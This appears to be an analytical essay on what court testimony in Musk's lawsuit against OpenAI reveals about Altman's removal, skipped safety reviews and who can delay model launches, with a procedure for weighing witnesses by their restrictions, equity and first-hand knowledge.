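A deposition is sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial. A LessWrong user posted parts of Sutskever's as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which jumps from page 169 to page 300. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained during the session that Sutskever's side had designated the testimony "highly confidential from the outset". The case also had a protective order, which restricts who may see sensitive evidence. When lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft accused Molo of breaching it with one of his questions, he withdrew the question.

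Time and memory also limited Sutskever's testimony. His lawyer refused to make him available for more than seven hours and repeatedly objected that questions about the board were a waste of time. Sutskever could not remember when a director had asked him to put his complaints in writing, or exactly what the director had said.

The longest dispute was over whether Sutskever had to say what his stake in OpenAI was worth. Molo asked because the stake might bias him. Sutskever followed his lawyer's instruction not to give a number. He also said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, though he wasn't sure. The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* reports that the court rejected his claim that the figure was private. A magistrate judge ordered a second deposition, at which Sutskever again limited what he would say. *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt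 Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the magistrate then declined to let Musk start contempt proceedings.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever testified at the trial on 11 May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. Even with a court's help, Musk's lawyers had needed more than seven months to get this basic fact about a witness into the public record.

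Summaries of court records can also contain mistakes. Sutskever had written a second memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the court ordered him to produce it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) described this as a memo by Brockman, although Sutskever had testified that he drafted it.

### Four decisions before and after sworn evidence

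#### The removal of Altman

The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid. Later public statements by Toner and McCauley, and press reports based on unnamed sources, gave some reasons but left the sequence of events unclear.

Sutskever testified that he had talked to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and that one or more of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He said he wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also said he thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year.

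OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read Ilya Sutskever two claims from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article that relied on unnamed sources. Sutskever had not spoken to the article's reporter. He confirmed that he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, but denied that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal. He said he had thought they would not feel strongly either way.

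Sutskever also said that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he joined a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first.

Toner told the court in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal, and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This added little to what she had said on a podcast two years earlier. Sutskever's testimony added much more, probably because he had previously said much less than she had. His mutual agreement may have kept him quiet, but his stake, his public regret about the removal, or the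 demands of running a new company could also explain his silence.

#### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

Toner had said in May 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, but she did not say which ones. In his memo, Sutskever specifically accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, about Jason Kwon's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. This group is separate from the committee Zico Kolter now leads.

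Eddy asked Sutskever how he knew. He said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

Murati was in a better position to know. In a video deposition shown to jurors, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department did not think the review was necessary. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker had already published the story and named the model. Her testimony therefore revealed little new, but it meant the story was backed by a named witness who could be prosecuted for lying.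 Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

Sutskever's memo and Murati's deposition both rely on Murati's account, so they count as one witness. Her testimony also doesn't show that OpenAI released the model without a review. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that it had, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, explained that Schizer's job was to give opinions on facts Molo still had to prove, but someone who read only his answer could easily mistake the assumption for an established fact.

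It is not public whether Murati had signed a non-disparagement clause. Like Sutskever, she now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

#### GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in June 2024, about a version of GPT-4 that some colleagues believed had gone into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied the complaint, and readers had no way to check it.

At the trial, Campbell testified about what appears to be the same episode, in which GPT-4 became available in India before the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that this episode was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman. Her testimony makes Kokotajlo's complaint look stronger than it did in 2024. But she and Kokotajlo may have heard about the release from the same colleagues, so they are not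 necessarily independent witnesses.

Kokotajlo had refused the non-disparagement clause when he left. Campbell's contract status is not public, though she had already volunteered to criticise OpenAI in the brief. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", the company approached safety better than Musk's xAI did. A critic would have had little reason to mention this in her own blog post.

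#### Altman's knowledge of the exit terms

The leaked documents are better evidence on this question than Markov's sworn statement. Anyone can check Altman's signature on the agreement that threatened employees' equity, and that signature casts doubt on his 2024 denial.

Whether Altman lied depends on what he knew, and Markov could judge that only from what Altman said or did. The passages Goldman quotes include no conversation or email showing what Altman knew. It is unclear whether Markov was bound by a non-disparagement agreement, but he made the declaration after OpenAI released most signers from theirs in 2024.

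### What the verdict left undecided

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors answered only questions about the time limits, according to the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

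To decide whether Musk had sued too late, the jury had to consider whether any harm to him came before certain cut-off dates. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts these dates between August 2021 and August 2022. The board removed Altman more than a year after the last of them, so the jury didn't need to decide whether he had deceived Murati or the directors. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't show which side's witnesses were right about those events.

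### Which labs and subjects end up in court

Litigation has its own selection effect, because it exposes the companies people sue and the subjects they dispute. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. As a result, outsiders learned far more about Altman's candour than about how OpenAI tests its models.

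Judges further limit what witnesses can be asked about. Lawyers could ask about Altman's removal because a magistrate judge had ruled it relevant in July 2025, when he ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about it (summarised in MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). But Gonzalez Rogers stopped OpenAI from questioning Musk about his ketamine use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*.

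One lawsuit may also leave a company more exposed in the next. Days after the verdict, a New York magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions from the Musk case to people suing it over copyright, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported. She had earlier ordered the company to produce Brockman's journal, which had come to light in Musk's suit. But witnesses compelled to testify do not always give useful answers. In that earlier ruling, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she found that OpenAI's designated witness was not properly prepared and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

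Suppose two labs each mishandled five of their last 100 launches. A competitor sues the first, and its lawyers uncover four of the five. Nobody sues the second, and none of its mistakes becomes public. The first lab would look much worse, although the two labs have the same record. The 95 launches that went well at each lab would probably stay unknown, unless the first lab's lawyers had a reason to bring them up.

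Trial records sometimes include evidence favorable to a lab, which gives them an advantage over collections of complaints. Kolter's testimony that his committee had asked for two delays and met no pushback made OpenAI look more careful, and so did Campbell's comparison with xAI. No trial on this scale seems to have examined how Anthropic or Google DeepMind approves a launch.

### A procedure for finding out who can delay a launch

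Someone who wants to know who can delay a launch at OpenAI should first separate who has the formal authority from how that authority is used in practice. A published policy may establish who has it, but finding out how it is used requires witnesses. The researcher should then record what restricted each source from speaking, what equity they held, and what they were in a position to know.

| Source | Position when speaking | Restriction | OpenAI equity | What the source supports |
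|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 post | The company itself | Chose what to publish | Does not apply | The safety committee and the board may hold back a release |
| Zico Kolter | Current director, under oath | Confidentiality of the committee's proceedings | Unknown | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays caused by requests for data |
| Saachi Jain | Current head of safety systems | Terms not public | Unknown | The company's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
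| Mira Murati | Former executive, under oath | Not public | Unknown | What Altman told her about a safety review |
| Ilya Sutskever | Former director, under oath | Mutual non-disparagement, according to Piper | About $7 billion | Second-hand account of the same conversation |
| Rosie Campbell | Former employee, under oath | Not public | Unknown | GPT-4 became available in India before a review |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former employee, speaking voluntarily | Refused the exit clause; still under an NDA | Kept his vested units | Some colleagues believed that Microsoft had skipped testing |

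Because the table has many unknowns, it is useful to look for explicit statements that a person is free to speak. Kokotajlo, Hilton and O'Keefe have each made such a statement about non-disparagement. An interviewer can ask others whether they signed anything, whether it still binds them and whether they are allowed to answer. Someone who says she can criticise the company may still be under an NDA.

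Readers then need to separate facts from judgements, sometimes within a single answer. Kolter's count of two formal requests is a fact that the committee's minutes could confirm. His statement that he met no pushback is partly a judgement, because a colleague might have noticed pressure that he did not. Murati witnessed what Altman told her, but whether it was false depends on what the legal department had advised, which Kwon could help to settle.

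Finding at least one source from each type of exit also helps. Kolter and Jain still hold their positions, and Kokotajlo resigned because he lost confidence in the company. Campbell left after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team and she saw no other job there that she wanted. None of the three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 has publicly described how OpenAI decided on a launch. The most useful missing witness is probably a contented former employee who saw several ordinary launches, since she would know whether the delays Kolter described were unusual. Journalists have less reason to look for her than for a critic, so a researcher may need to contact her directly and offer confidentiality.

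Where testimony is still missing, the answer should be a range. Suppose OpenAI launched 20 models in the period Kolter described, and the two formal requests concerned different ones. The committee would then have formally asked to delay 10% of launches. The share it delayed in any way could be from 10% to 100%, because he didn't say how many launches were delayed by requests for data. That number would narrow the range considerably.

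There is fairly strong evidence that Kolter's committee can delay a launch at OpenAI and has done so. The evidence about who else can is much weaker, since nobody has said publicly who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Before the committee had this power, GPT-4 apparently became available in India without the internal review, so a formal check did not always control a partner's release of the model.

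The same table for Anthropic or Google DeepMind would rest mainly on the companies' own documents. These can show who has the authority to stop a launch, but the entry for who has used it should stay "unknown" until someone with first-hand knowledge speaks or testifies.
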